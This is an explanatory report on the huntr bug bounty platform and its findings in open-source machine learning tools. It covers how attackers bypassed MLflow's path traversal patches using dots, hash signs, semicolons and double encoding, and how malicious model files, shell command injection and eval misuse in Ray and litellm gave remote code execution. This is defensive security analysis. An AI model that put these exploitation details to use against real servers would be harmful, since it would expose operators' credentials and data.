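# Adam Nygate on vulnerabilities found in open-source machine learning tooling

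## Nygate, huntr and the move to machine learning software, 2020 to 2023

Adam Nygate, a technologist, founded huntr, an online platform that paid outside researchers "bug bounties" for finding security flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and change. Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024) explain in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty...* that Google and Microsoft run bounty programmes for their own products, and that most other programmes use shared platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd. huntr covered projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The maintainers of such projects, who are responsible for the code and its releases, typically have no security background and little funding.

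Nygate's company 418sec launched huntr in early 2020. Protect AI, a Seattle firm that sells security products for AI systems, bought huntr in August 2023 and narrowed its scope to AI and machine learning software. The vulnerability reports that followed concern tools such as MLflow, H2O-3 and Ray, which engineers use to build and run models. These reports make up a good part of the public evidence on how secure that software is.

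Most of the published biography of Nygate comes from huntr. In the introduction to an episode of the platform's podcast, bug huntr's *It's about the journey not the destination*, huntr's staff called him chief executive and "the brain behind the idea". They said he started programming as a boy by writing hacks for the zombie mode of *Call of Duty*.

### The argument of 2020

The fullest statement of why huntr existed is *How a startup wants to help secure the open source ecosystem*, a guest post on Amazon Web Services' open-source blog by Nygate, Mimoni and Slome, all co-founders of 418sec. Amazon was supporting their company with free cloud credits at the time. They begin with "many eyes", the old idea that public code becomes safer because many developers read it and somebody notices the mistakes. They accept the idea, but write that developers concentrate on a small subset of open-source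 code and on projects with direct corporate sponsors, which leaves most of the ecosystem potentially less secure.

They then review the existing remedies, none of which gives anyone a direct reason to write a fix. Some platforms let companies pay developers for new features rather than repairs. Scanning tools, which the founders call open-source "antivirus", look for known vulnerabilities but do not always supply a solution. Sponsorship programmes give a project a monthly sum without asking for anything specific in return, so sponsors cannot count on getting help when they need it.

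huntr paid for the fix. Organisations told 418sec which open-source programs they depended on, and 418sec turned the vulnerabilities in them into bounties. A developer downloaded the code, wrote a repair and received $25 once 418sec had approved it. The best contributors could become "sheriffs", with pay for reviewing other people's repairs. The founders reported that more than 60% of issues had a fix since the launch.

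That figure is hard to use because the founders gave neither the number of issues nor the rate at which similar flaws get fixed without a bounty. 418sec also approved the fixes itself, so the projects' own maintainers had not necessarily adopted every fix it counted. The post is a general argument about where attention goes in open source. It does not deal with machine learning, and huntr had no particular focus on AI in 2020.

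### Becoming an issuer of vulnerability records

In April 2021, huntr became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), one of the organisations allowed to issue CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifiers. Each public identifier, such as CVE-2024-2928, refers to one known vulnerability, so that scanner makers and server administrators can be sure they mean the same flaw. Most CNAs can number flaws in their own products, but some can also number flaws in other people's software that no other CNA covers, as SecurityWeek explained in *Over 50 New CVE Numbering Authorities Announced in 2022*. huntr joined the second group. The CVE Program's *New CNA* (2021) announced it as a UK-based authority for third-party code reported to huntr.dev, the platform's address at the time.

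Records on the CVE list pass to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). According to MITRE's *Supplemental Details* (2022), the NVD adds analysis, a classification of the weakness and a CVSS score, which rates potential severity from 0 to 10. Many security scanners use the NVD, so a report that huntr accepted could lead to an alert at a company that had never heard of huntr.

NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, compared the ratings behind huntr's severity scores with those of its own analysts. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for huntr.dev* (2023), dated five days before the sale was announced, reports that the two sets of ratings agreed on 242 of 320 values, or 75.6%. For one flaw from 2021, huntr had rated the attack as complex and dependent on user action, while the NVD analyst rated it as low in complexity and requiring no user action. Such disagreements can change a score considerably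 in either direction.

Kenna Security's *By the Numbers* (2023) lists huntr.dev among the five CNAs that published the most CVEs in 2022, along with GitHub and Microsoft. Kenna Security also reported that just over 4% of published vulnerabilities pose a real risk to organisations, so a high rank reveals little about how dangerous a CNA's CVEs are. RadicalNotion.AI's *What is the @huntrdev CNA?* counts 1,582 CVEs under huntr's old identity since 2021, 162 of them critical, and finds none in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. The product that appears most often is Vim, a text editor. Protect AI therefore bought a large crowd with practice in general software.

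### The sale and the relaunch

Protect AI's chief executive, Ian Swanson, told DataBreachToday that the company had tried huntr at the end of 2022 (Novinson, 2023). He said the group had been fast and had gone very deep into machine learning packages. The companies did not disclose the price of the deal. More than 125 machine learning repositories were in scope from the start, with payments of up to $50,000 for certain critical flaws. The first contest concerned Transformers, a popular library from the AI company Hugging Face.

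Protect AI also had a product in mind when it bought huntr. It planned to feed huntr's findings into AI Radar, the tool it sold to companies, and said that its customers would be able to discover flaws weeks before the public did. The firm that ran the bounties and published the results therefore also sold protection against the flaws they uncovered. This conflict of interest matters little for individual flaws, which anyone can check against the open code, but it matters more for the company's general statements about the field.

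When Protect AI announced the relaunch of huntr on 8 August 2023, its release included two sentences from Nygate. He said that "huntr's mission now exclusively centers on discovering and addressing OSS AI/ML vulnerabilities" (OSS is open-source software), which would promote trust, data security and responsible deployment, and that he was thrilled to expand the rewards for researchers. He did not say there how insecure machine learning software was. Swanson called the intersection of security and AI "underinvested", and Phil Wylie, a penetration tester (someone who attacks systems with their owners' permission), said that research into AI and machine learning systems was often overlooked. Chloé Messdaghi, Protect AI's head of threat research, spoke about transparency and fair pay.

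The statistics in the release also come from Protect AI. Citing the software firm Synopsys, the company wrote that open-source components make up nearly 80% of the code in a sector that groups AI and machine learning with big data and business intelligence, and that more than 40% of the sector's codebases contain high-risk vulnerabilities. The 2023 Synopsys report that Ayala and colleagues cite gives figures of 76% and 48% respectively for codebases across all industries, so by these measures AI software was about as exposed as other software.

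In unsigned answers to users, huntr promised to honour existing bounties on reports validated by 30 November 2023. After that date, it would pay only for reports about AI and machine learning projects on its list. Maintainers of other projects lost the service, and huntr advised them to save their data elsewhere. huntr admitted that this was a change from the original vision. The change was considerable, since the complaint in the 2020 post was that most of open source got too little attention, and the relaunched platform no longer covered most of it. huntr justified the change by saying that efforts to secure the software supply chain had overlooked AI.

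### What the tools do and why they are worth attacking

Machine learning tooling is the software used to create, train and run models. In 2024, on the MLSecOps Podcast's *AI Threat Research*, Dan McInerney, Protect AI's lead threat researcher, used the example of a model that predicts house prices. An engineer creates the model with a library such as TensorFlow and trains it on data from past sales. One run is rarely enough, so the engineer tries dozens of settings. A tracking server such as MLflow keeps the settings, accuracy and finished model file of each run, so that colleagues can compare them in a browser. If the job is too big for one computer, Ray spreads it over many. H2O-3 lets people train models without writing much code. Once the team has picked the best version, a serving system loads the model file and responds to requests. An estate agent's website, for example, sends the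 size and location of a house and gets back a price.

Teams often have the tracking server save model files to cloud storage, so the server needs credentials for the cloud account. It also has access to the models and, usually, the training data. A flaw that lets a stranger read files from the server's disk may therefore expose credentials that give access to much more than the server. Protect AI described a flaw that its researchers had found in MLflow before the relaunch in this way. A flaw that lets a stranger write files is worse in some respects, because whoever replaces the model file controls the predictions, and some file formats can run hidden code on the machine that loads them.

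McInerney pointed out that ordinary websites also take uploads, but they tend to store a picture somewhere safe and leave it there. Machine learning tools are designed to accept large amounts of data from remote users, read and process it, and return files. He called the uploads and downloads "a very hot spot" for flaws in all the projects on huntr's list.

huntr built its prices around the same concern. It asked of each report whether the flaw allowed someone to read or write models or training data, and where the answer was yes it might multiply the bounty by up to ten. Ordinary software flaws still counted if they affected an AI system.

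Most of the work involved ordinary flaws. Marcello Salvati, who assessed incoming reports with McInerney, said on the same podcast that 99% of what was on huntr was traditional network services and web applications, and that an experienced web tester would notice almost no difference. This fits poorly with the 2023 release, in which Protect AI had blamed a critical lack of AI skills among security researchers. If Salvati was right, many people could already find these flaws but had not been looking, which is close to what the founders had written about open source in 2020.

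### A report's passage through huntr

Suppose a researcher discovered that the tracking server in the example would return any file on its disk. Her next steps depended on the year, because huntr kept revising its rules. Under huntr's *Participation Guidelines* as of September 2025, she first filled in a form, describing how she had installed the software and attaching a proof of concept, a demonstration that the flaw works. She had to run it on her own copy of the software, since huntr did not accept tests against live systems.

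Only the researcher, the maintainers whom huntr contacted and the site's administrators could read the report. Huntr had at first kept its disclosures in an open GitHub repository, where anybody could study them and attempt a fix. Maintainers seem to prefer private disclosure, which was one of the two benefits they rated most important in the surveys by Ayala and colleagues. Under the April 2024 version of huntr's *Terms of Service*, the researcher lost her bounty if she approached the project through any other channel without huntr's agreement.

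huntr then invited the maintainer to confirm or reject the flaw. If nobody answered, huntr's own staff ruled on the report within a 45-day window. The terms of 2024 had still described validation as a matter between researcher and maintainer, although Salvati said that same year that he and McInerney were the first to read what came in. A maintainer could also accept a report and ask for no CVE. huntr generally respected that, but reserved the right to overrule the maintainer where a flaw put a large number of users at significant risk.

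Researchers received the bounty and, where applicable, a CVE once their report was confirmed. huntr paid monthly, typically on the 25th, and the 2024 terms allowed up to two months between validation and payment. The person who wrote the accepted fix, usually the maintainer, received a separate reward, which those terms put at about 25% of the discovery bounty. The $25 that the founders advertised in 2020 was for a fix, but by 2024 most of the money went to the person who found the vulnerability.

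Reports became public 90 days after submission, unless the maintainer made a reasonable request for more time. The deadline applied whether or not the flaw had been patched, so details of an unrepaired flaw could become public if the maintainer did not respond.

For researchers, a CVE was part of the reward. McInerney said on a podcast that CVEs look "phenomenal" on a résumé. When Ayala and colleagues asked maintainers to rank the difficulties of handling bounty reports, the top two were hunters who cared mainly about money or CVEs and the pressure to review their reports. Help with creating CVEs ranked second from last among the platform features that maintainers found useful.

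The pressure helped to end the programme. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, acquired huntr in July 2025, and huntr set 30 June 2026 as the last day for new reports on open-source software. It would lock any remaining reports a month later and keep unprocessed ones private. A separate programme for flaws in model file formats stayed open, but huntr otherwise turned to contests in which people attack AI agents in environments it controls. It gave the burden on maintainers as a major reason for the change, and its team also cited in *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* duplicate reports and arguments over CVSS scores. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many widely used open-source projects, stopped accepting reports from the platform. Its security team wrote in *huntr.com discontinued* that "the volume exploded and the quality imploded", perhaps because other bounty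 programmes had closed or because of language models. The team had told huntr of its decision but received no response.

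## MLflow's file-access flaws and the patches that were bypassed, 2023 to 2026

A tracking server constantly opens files for its users. In the house-price example, an engineer asks for the file of one model version, and the server adds the file's name to the path of its storage folder and sends back whatever is there. In a file path, "../" means "go up one folder". If the server doesn't check the name it is given, anyone can add enough of these steps to leave the storage folder and reach any other file on the disk. Programmers call this path traversal. It commonly leads to local file inclusion, in which the server returns the contents of its own private files.

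The server can return only files that its account can read. Besides cloud credentials, these often include SSH keys, which let their holder log in to other machines. Path traversal can also occur in code that writes or deletes files. MLflow had flaws of this kind every year from 2023 to 2026, and several bypassed the patch for an earlier one.

### The flaw of March 2023

McInerney found CVE-2023-1177 and reported it privately to the MLflow project. When a user registers a new version of a model, the request includes a "source", the location of that version's files. MLflow accepted and stored any location, including folders on the server unrelated to models. When someone later requested a file from that model version, MLflow fetched it from the stored location.

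Attackers did not have to log in, because MLflow had no authentication mechanism at the time, Constantin reported in *Critical flaw in AI testing framework MLflow*, an article for the security magazine CSO. Administrators could put a password-protected proxy server in front of it, but almost none of those with public servers did. Seven in ten of the public servers used Amazon's cloud storage, so they probably held Amazon credentials too. An attacker could also point the source straight at the cloud storage and take the models. The flaw, which McInerney called "pretty brutal," had a CVSS score of 10.

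Protect AI counted over 800 publicly reachable MLflow servers in its announcement, *AIØD*. By June 2023, when it published *Hacking AI*, the count had risen from 867 to more than 1,000. The company called this a 25% increase, which would mean about 1,080 servers. The counts include servers whether or not they had been patched, but exclude those on internal networks. McInerney said his contacts at various Fortune 500 companies had all confirmed using MLflow internally.

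MLflow's maintainers fixed the flaw within days, in version 2.2.1, and Protect AI praised their speed. Constantin noticed that the release notes did not mention a security fix. Administrators who relied on the notes therefore had no particular reason to update.

The details became public on 23 March. Four days later, iamnoooob, a user of huntr, reported a way around the patch. Protect AI was already running a bounty programme for AI tools on huntr, months before it bought the platform. The patch made MLflow reject sources that started at the root of the server's disk, but iamnoooob got past the check by adding a single dot to the path. A dot means "this folder" and doesn't change where a path leads, but the check no longer recognised the path as one it should reject.

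On 20 April a GitHub user, pakesson-truesec, reported a second bypass, this time privately to MLflow. Many teams keep their model files on a separate file server, and the new attack added "../" steps to the end of an address on that server. This let an attacker read files elsewhere on the server, but not files on the MLflow machine's own disk.

Protect AI wrote that version 2.2.3 stopped the original attack and both bypasses. But MLflow's advisories, collected in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package*, include a remote file access flaw that affected every version before 2.3.1. An administrator who followed Protect AI's advice and stopped at 2.2.3 may still have been exposed.

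### The January 2024 report

By January 2024 huntr had more than 13,000 members. On 18 January, Protect AI published a report on their recent findings (SiliconANGLE, *Protect AI finds vulnerabilities in open-source AI and machine learning tools*, 2024). Protect AI (2024) presented MLflow as the main concern and listed eight flaws. Five of them were in MLflow (SecurityWeek, *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Open Source AI/ML Platforms*), and the other three were in Transformers, ClearML (a platform for automating machine learning experiments) and Paddle.

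| Software | CVE | What an attacker could do | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow | CVE-2023-6831 | Delete any file on the server | Critical, 10 |
| MLflow | CVE-2024-0520 | Overwrite files through a crafted dataset | Critical, 10 |
| MLflow | CVE-2023-6977 | Read private files | Critical, 10 |
| MLflow | CVE-2023-6709 | Run code through a malicious "recipe" | Critical, 10 |
| MLflow | – | Make the server send requests to internal machines | High |
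| Transformers | CVE-2023-7018 | Run code hidden in a vocabulary file | Critical |
| ClearML | CVE-2023-6778 | Plant a script in a project description or report | High |
| Paddle | CVE-2024-0521 | Inject commands | Critical |

Protect AI's scores for the last four rows ranged from 7.5 to 9.6.

Three of the MLflow flaws with a score of 10 involved file paths. In the deletion flaw, MLflow checked a path and then converted it to another form before deleting the file, so the path it checked was not the path it used. In the dataset flaw, MLflow took a file name from the data's remote source without cleaning it, so whoever controlled that source could choose where on the disk the file was saved. The reading flaw let attackers bypass a safety check on certain operating systems. CVE-2023-6709 instead involved recipes, which are ready-made sequences of training steps. MLflow processed a recipe's configuration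 in a way that could execute code inside it.

Protect AI also explained how overwriting a file can lead to remote code execution. The attacker can replace the SSH keys that control who can log in, or edit a file of commands that the machine runs when a user next logs in, and neither step involves the machine learning software.

The score of 10 for reading files looks high. SecurityWeek's *Eight Vulnerabilities Disclosed in the AI Development Supply Chain*, about Protect AI's report of the following month, lists another local file inclusion flaw in MLflow with a score of 7.5. The harm from such a flaw depends on what is on the disk, and the scorers may have made different assumptions about that.

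Protect AI said it had told maintainers about each flaw at least 45 days before publication. MLflow's maintainers had fixed all the reported flaws in their software by version 2.9.2, and the flaws did not affect customers of Databricks, which created MLflow and runs its own version. BeyondMachines' *Four maximum severity issues reported in MLFlow* says the report identified MLflow as the most vulnerable open-source machine learning framework. The report cannot support that ranking because it lists only what bounty hunters submitted over a few weeks.

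### How a check on one part of an address misses another

MLflow accepts storage locations written as web addresses, and the next group of flaws came from how it split these addresses into parts. For example, the invented address `https://example.org/models/house?version=2#/../../private` has five parts.

| Part | Text | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | https | How to fetch the file |
| Host | example.org | Which machine to ask |
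| Path | /models/house | Which file to fetch |
| Query | version=2 | Extra settings |
| Fragment | /../../private | A place within the file |

Suppose a program may open files only in its "models" folder. Its safety check splits the address into parts, finds no "../" in the path and approves it. Another part of the program then removes the scheme and the host and uses the rest as a file path. The question mark and the hash sign have no special meaning in a file path, so the program treats "house?version=2#" as a folder name, goes up two levels from it and reaches "private", which is outside "models". If the maintainers extend the check to the query, this address still passes, because the "../" steps are in the fragment.

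The first of these MLflow flaws was CVE-2023-6909, which scored 7.5 in February 2024. The maintainers' patch dealt with path traversal steps hidden in the query string. OpenCVE (2024) describes CVE-2024-1483, published in April 2024, as an attack on version 2.9.2 that used "#" in place of "?". CVE-2024-2928 also involved the fragment, the part of a URL after "#". The security company Intruder calls it a bypass of a patch that had covered only the query string. Version 2.11.3 fixed it. A third bypass, CVE-2024-3848, affected version 2.11.0, and GitLab lists it as another use of "#" to get around the fix for CVE-2023-6909. GCVE's copy of the record gives huntr's title for it as "Path Traversal Bypass".

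Three CVEs involved the same punctuation mark, so a count of CVEs can exaggerate the number of separate mistakes. OpenCVE also lists a modest EPSS score of 2.7% for one of them, CVE-2024-1483. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

GitLab also lists a variant that used a semicolon, which introduces an address's parameters, instead of a hash sign. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1641* describes another flaw, in which MLflow decoded an address twice. Web addresses can represent a character such as a slash by a code, and an attacker who encoded the "../" steps twice could get them past a check that ran after the first decoding. The flaw let attackers delete whole directories in versions up to 2.9.2, despite the earlier fix for CVE-2023-6831.

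CVE-2024-8859 followed in March 2025. According to AVID (2025), a database of AI vulnerabilities, MLflow 2.15.1 checked only the path of a URL and ignored its query and parameters, repeating the original mistake in a different part of the code. The flaw affected only teams that had connected the Databricks file system (DBFS) to a local folder.

### The same route in 2025 and 2026

The Zero Day Initiative, a bounty programme run by the security company Trend Micro, also received a report in May 2025 about how MLflow handled model file paths. The flaw became CVE-2025-11201. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Model Creation Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) states that an attacker could run code on the server without logging in. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025100624* (2025) adds that the attacker would first upload a file to a location of their choice. A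 second report, in July 2025, concerned the paths of artifacts, MLflow's name for the files a run produces. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2033* (2026) gives that flaw a score of 8.1.

The Zero Day Initiative published the first advisory 127 days after the report and the second (2026) after 197 days. Both linked to a fix, but the publication dates don't show when the maintainers finished it, so they are weak evidence that the maintainers had become slower at fixing flaws than in 2023.

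huntr's researchers kept finding such flaws as well. An archive file contains the names of the files packed inside it, and these names can include "../" steps. Before version 3.7.0, MLflow unpacked certain archives without checking the names, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-15036* (2026), so a malicious archive could overwrite files outside the intended folder. The score was 9.6.

CVE-2026-2614, published in May 2026, reopened the route that McInerney had found three years before. By then, MLflow also managed language model applications and could store prompts, the written instructions for a language model, alongside models. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-2614* (2026), if a user marked a new entry as a prompt, MLflow skipped the check on its source. The user could name any folder on the server, and the code that later returned the files did not check whether the entry was a prompt.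 As in 2023, the attacker needed no login. The flaw affected version 3.9.0 and earlier, and version 3.10.0 fixed it.

Another flaw involving the source field emerged in August 2026. By then, MLflow checked that a source was inside the proper folder, but not that the user had permission to read the files there. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-69148* (2026) explains that a logged-in user could therefore register a model version that pointed to another user's files and download them. Version 3.15.0 added the permission check.

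### Why the flaws kept coming back

The most common cause of the bypasses was a patch that handled only one form of input. The maintainers blocked the input from the last report, and the next reporter got the same effect with a dot, a hash sign, a semicolon or a second layer of encoding. A more general fix would decode the address once, find the file it finally leads to, and check that the file is in the permitted folder immediately before opening it. This would have stopped most of the bypasses of 2023 and 2024, but not CVE-2026-69148, in which the location was permitted but the user lacked authorization.

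Some of the later flaws came from new features. The prompt flaw arose when engineers added prompt storage to MLflow and made an exception to a check that earlier reports had shown to be necessary. GitLab also lists newer parts of the server, including one for submitting jobs, that anyone could use without a password even when the administrator had turned on password protection.

The attention MLflow received must have raised the count too. Protect AI wrote in 2023 that others had begun examining the same code after its announcement, and from then on huntr paid people to do so. JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* counts 15 critical CVEs in MLflow over two years and attributes such numbers to the immaturity of machine learning as a field. It is hard to separate the effect of immaturity from that of popularity without knowing how many hours researchers spent on MLflow and on the older software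 in the comparison.

The bypasses are better evidence than the totals, because scrutiny can explain why somebody found a hole in a patch within four days but not why the hole was there. MLflow also doesn't fit well with the argument huntr's founders made in 2020, that code with corporate sponsors got most of the attention and was safer as a result. Databricks backed MLflow, and it had 13 million downloads a month when McInerney found that strangers could read files on its server.

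### MLflow's defaults and the attacks of August 2026

MLflow's maintainers never suggested leaving the tracking server open to the internet. In their 2023 advisories, they described the danger as affecting users who did not limit who could query the server. According to MLflow's documentation, the server by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and the maintainers advise against opening it on a public network without a proxy or a private connection. The owners of the hundreds of servers that Protect AI counted had therefore probably changed a setting. Many had a reason to, since a tracking server is of little use to a team if only one computer can reach it, and common cloud set-ups typically require the change, according to the documentation.

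Even a local server could be attacked through DNS rebinding, in which a malicious website uses a visitor's browser to send commands to a program on the visitor's own computer. MITRE's *DNS Rebinding Vulnerability in mlflow/mlflow* (2026), a record that huntr issued, describes such a flaw in versions up to 3.4.0. MLflow 3.5.0 introduced a security layer, on by default, against this and related attacks. It checks the host name to which a request is addressed and restricts which websites may send requests through a browser. The maintainers write in MLflow's guide that the default settings suit local development, that production servers need explicit configuration, and that two alternative ways of running the server do not support the layer.

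The file-access patches do not require users to log in. MLflow has added password protection since 2023, but administrators must switch it on, and GitLab lists a flaw in which the configuration file came with a default password.

The lack of a login mattered in August 2026, when attackers exploited CVE-2026-64849, a server-side request forgery flaw. Such flaws let an outsider make a server send requests to machines the outsider cannot reach. MLflow can send automatic notifications, called webhooks, to an address that a user supplies. MITRE's *MLflow* (2026) records that the server checked this address but not any address it was then redirected to. An attacker could redirect it to the internal service that gives cloud machines their credentials, and MLflow would return the response.

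Version 3.10.0 had added a protection against this kind of request, but the redirect bypassed it. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports that the default server still offered the webhook functions without authentication. The security firm WatchTowr saw attacks on cloud-hosted servers within hours of the flaw receiving its CVE number. MLflow's maintainers fixed the flaw in version 3.15.0. On 19 August the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and urged federal agencies to install the patch within two weeks.

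## Protect AI's vulnerability reports and the flaws they listed, from November 2023

huntr's researchers examined many tools besides MLflow, and Protect AI published their findings in a series of roughly monthly reports. Protect AI (2023) opened the series in November with 15 flaws in software such as H2O-3, MLflow and Ray. The company's author page for these posts, Protect AI's *Threat Research*, lists the reports up to April 2024 as the work of its threat research team, to which McInerney and Salvati belonged. The reports do not quote Nygate.

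Each report explained a few flaws in some detail. A table gave the severity of every flaw, whether the maintainers had fixed it and what users should do. Up to August 2024, Protect AI wrote that it had given maintainers at least 45 days' notice before publication. In September, it still said it had told them beforehand, but no longer specified a minimum period.

The last report in the series appears to be from October 2024. It included three critical flaws and 18 of high severity, according to Slashdot's *AI Bug Bounty Program Finds 34 Flaws in Open-Source Tools*, which quotes the trade magazine SC World. Protect AI was also publishing flaws in Sightline, a searchable database it launched in May 2024 and continuously updated with huntr's findings. Anyone could browse the published entries, and companies that paid could see other flaws about 30 days early, on average. Those flaws already had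 a fix but were not yet public, according to the database's front page, Protect AI's *The First AI/ML Supply Chain Vulnerability Database*. The page reported 171 flaws identified in 90 days, 56 of them not yet public.

### What the 220% measures

Protect AI (2024) listed 48 flaws in April and correctly reported this as 220% growth from the 15 in November. But it listed only eight flaws in January, eight in February and nine in March. After April the number fell to 32 in May, 31 in June and 20 in each of the next three months, before rising to 34 in October. The same kind of comparison between April and September shows a 58% decline.

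These numbers depend on how many people were looking and how quickly somebody checked their reports. Daryan Dehghanpisheh, a co-founder of Protect AI, told SecurityWeek that huntr got perhaps three submissions a week when it relaunched in August 2023 and more than 15 a day by the time of the February report. Submissions therefore rose at least 25-fold while the published reports got shorter. Protect AI credited the growth to its community's efforts, which is a reasonable explanation, and the increase does not show that AI software had become less secure.

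The monthly numbers can't be added up either, because Protect AI listed some flaws more than once. In July, it repeated a flaw in the handling of Windows file paths from June and another from May. In August, it repeated an entry for Paddle from May.

Dehghanpisheh also described the programme as a way to find customers, and said paying bounties was "cheaper than paying a salesperson". Protect AI therefore had a commercial reason to publish large numbers, and press coverage sometimes overstated them. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Protect AI warns of increasing security risks in open-source AI and ML* (2024) reported 20 critical flaws "across various large language models". Protect AI's table rates four of the 20 as critical, and the flaws were in tools, not models. The table gives a score of 0.0 and no severity rating to one of the three flaws the July report highlighted, which was in the machine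 learning platform ZenML.

### Models that run code when a program loads them

Many of the worst flaws allowed remote code execution, which means someone could run their own commands on a machine over the network. One way to do this is to hide the commands in a model.

A trained model is mostly a large set of numbers, and a program has to rebuild it from a file before using it to make predictions. Programmers call this deserialization, and Python programs have long used a format called pickle for it. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, explains that a pickle file contains a simple program for reconstructing the stored object, and that loading the file runs this program. Whoever makes the file can therefore choose what the computer does when somebody loads it.

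H2O-3 had the same problem with models written in Java. Users could upload these models remotely, and the server executed the code inside them. According to SecurityWeek's *Over a Dozen Exploitable Vulnerabilities Found in AI/ML Tools*, the server was exposed to the network by default and did not require a login, so a stranger could take over the machine by uploading a malicious model. This flaw, CVE-2023-6016, had a score of 10. BentoML, a tool for turning models into web services, deserialized data from ordinary requests, so an attacker could exploit it with one crafted request, without supplying a model.

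A program can avoid the danger by using a format that holds only numbers and simple text. If it must accept formats that can contain code, it can restrict which functions a file may call and who may upload one. PyTorch Serve, which runs models made with the PyTorch library, executed code from uploaded models when it deployed them. Its maintainers responded by updating the security documentation, which left administrators to read the warning and keep the server away from untrusted networks.

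Users are also at risk when they download a malicious model. In February 2024, Protect AI described a deserialization flaw that a huntr member called zpbrent had found in Hugging Face's Transformers library. The flaw was potentially "wormable", meaning an attack could spread by itself from one victim to the next.

huntr did not normally treat the ability to open a pickle file as a flaw. Its guidelines said that it would probably mark reports about local libraries that load such files as informational, unless remote users could upload the files to a server. A separate programme covered the files themselves. Huntr's *Submit a Model Format vulnerability* offered up to $1,500 for flaws in pickle files and up to $3,000 for other formats. It accepted hidden "backdoors" in models as well as deserialization flaws. The higher price for other formats makes sense, since people already knew that pickle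 was unsafe.

Researchers found such flaws in newer formats. Mevlüt Akçam, a huntr member, discovered CVE-2025-1550 in Keras, a library for building neural networks. According to huntr, code hidden in a malformed Keras model ran as soon as someone loaded the file.

In April 2025, Palo Alto Networks reported a similar problem to the developers of three more libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, which came from researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. Uni2TS and FlexTok used safetensors, a format designed to hold a model's numbers without any code. But a program also needs to know how to assemble the model, so these libraries read the names of its components from accompanying text and passed them to a function in Hydra, a configuration tool maintained by Meta. The function could create those components, but it could also call any other function named in the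 text, including ones that execute code, so storing the numbers in safetensors gave no protection.

The developers of all three libraries added lists of permitted components. NeMo's fix also loads the named component and checks what it is. Hydra's developers instead wrote a list of forbidden functions, which was not yet in a release as of January 2026. Unit 42 found the list trivial to evade, because it recognises only exact matches and a function can be reached under several names. Hydra's documentation warns users not to rely on it. MLflow patches that looked for a particular spelling of a path failed in a similar way when the path was spelled differently.

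NeMo had probably contained the flaw since at least 2020, and more than 700 models on Hugging Face used its format in January 2026. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious files that exploited any of the three flaws. It had counted over 100 Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way. Those libraries are places to check, but using Hydra does not by itself make them vulnerable. Palo Alto Networks had a commercial interest in the findings, since its product Prisma AIRS discovered the three flaws.

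The public may learn less about later flaws of this kind. huntr closed its programme for open-source software but kept the one for model files, for which it could not promise CVEs or publication dates. Under huntr's *Participation Terms* with Palo Alto Networks, researchers agree not to disclose their contributions to any third party, while the company may share them as it likes.

### User input that becomes code or commands

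A flaw in Ray's web interface, CVE-2023-6019, let attackers run code remotely without using a model. The interface let users request a profile of a running program, which shows where the program spends its time. The request included the name of an output format. Ray inserted this name into a text command without checking it and passed the command to the shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer. An attacker could therefore enter commands in place of the format name. The flaw scored 10, and Ray did not require a login by default.

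This kind of flaw is simple to fix. The server can check the requested format against a short list of supported ones and start the profiling program directly, without a shell that might interpret part of the format name as a new command.

litellm, which passes requests to language models from different companies, had two flaws of this type. One involved templates, which are texts with blanks for a program to fill in. The template engine that litellm used, Jinja, can also evaluate expressions inside a template. litellm gave it text from users without cleaning it, so a user could submit an expression that ran commands on the server. In August 2024, Protect AI scored this at 9.8 and told users to upgrade to version 1.34.42. Developers can prevent such attacks by keeping users' text out of the template itself, or by running the engine in a restricted environment.

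To exploit the other litellm flaw, from the September report, an attacker first changed the server's settings through a function for updating its configuration. litellm later passed a setting to eval, a Python function that executes text as code. AnythingLLM, an application for using language models with one's own documents, had a similar flaw in May. An attacker could write code into a settings file and then trigger it with further requests. A check on incoming requests can miss this kind of attack because the text looks like an ordinary setting when it arrives, so it is safer not to use eval on settings at all.

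### Missing permission checks

Lunary is a toolkit for developers of language model applications. Several organisations can use the same installation, each with its own projects, datasets and prompts. Lunary often lacked a check on whether a logged-in user was allowed to see or change the record they requested.

The Hacker News quotes Protect AI's explanation of a flaw in Lunary from October 2024. A logged-in user who sent a request to update their own prompt could replace its ID with the ID of somebody else's prompt, and Lunary would update that one instead. Security researchers call this an insecure direct object reference, because the server accepts the ID without checking whose prompt it is. SecurityWeek's *Easily Exploitable Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Open Source AI/ML Tools* reported that another flaw, CVE-2024-4146, let users access a different organisation's projects. According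 to the August report, people removed from an organisation could still read and delete its templates because their old access tokens still worked.

Fixing such flaws means making the server look up, on every request, who owns a record and what the user may currently do with it. Hiding a button is not enough, because a user can still send the request directly to the server. AnythingLLM's interface did not let managers create administrator accounts, but Protect AI reported in March 2024 that they could do so this way.

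These flaws have little to do with machine learning. An online shop that let one customer open another's invoices would have the same problem.

### How a flaw scores 7.5 or 10

The scores in the reports come from version 3.1 of the CVSS standard, a formula that combines eight ratings. Four describe how easy the attack is, and three describe the harm to confidentiality (whether the attacker can read data), integrity (whether they can change it) and availability (whether they can stop the system from working). The eighth, scope, covers whether the harm reaches beyond the vulnerable component.

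Take an attack that works over the network, is not complex, and needs neither a login nor any action by a user. The standard gives each of these ratings a number, and multiplying them produces the exploitability:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

If the attacker can only read files, confidentiality is rated High, which counts as 0.56, and the other two harms count as zero. The impact is then 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. Adding the exploitability score gives 7.482, which is rounded up to 7.5 under the standard.

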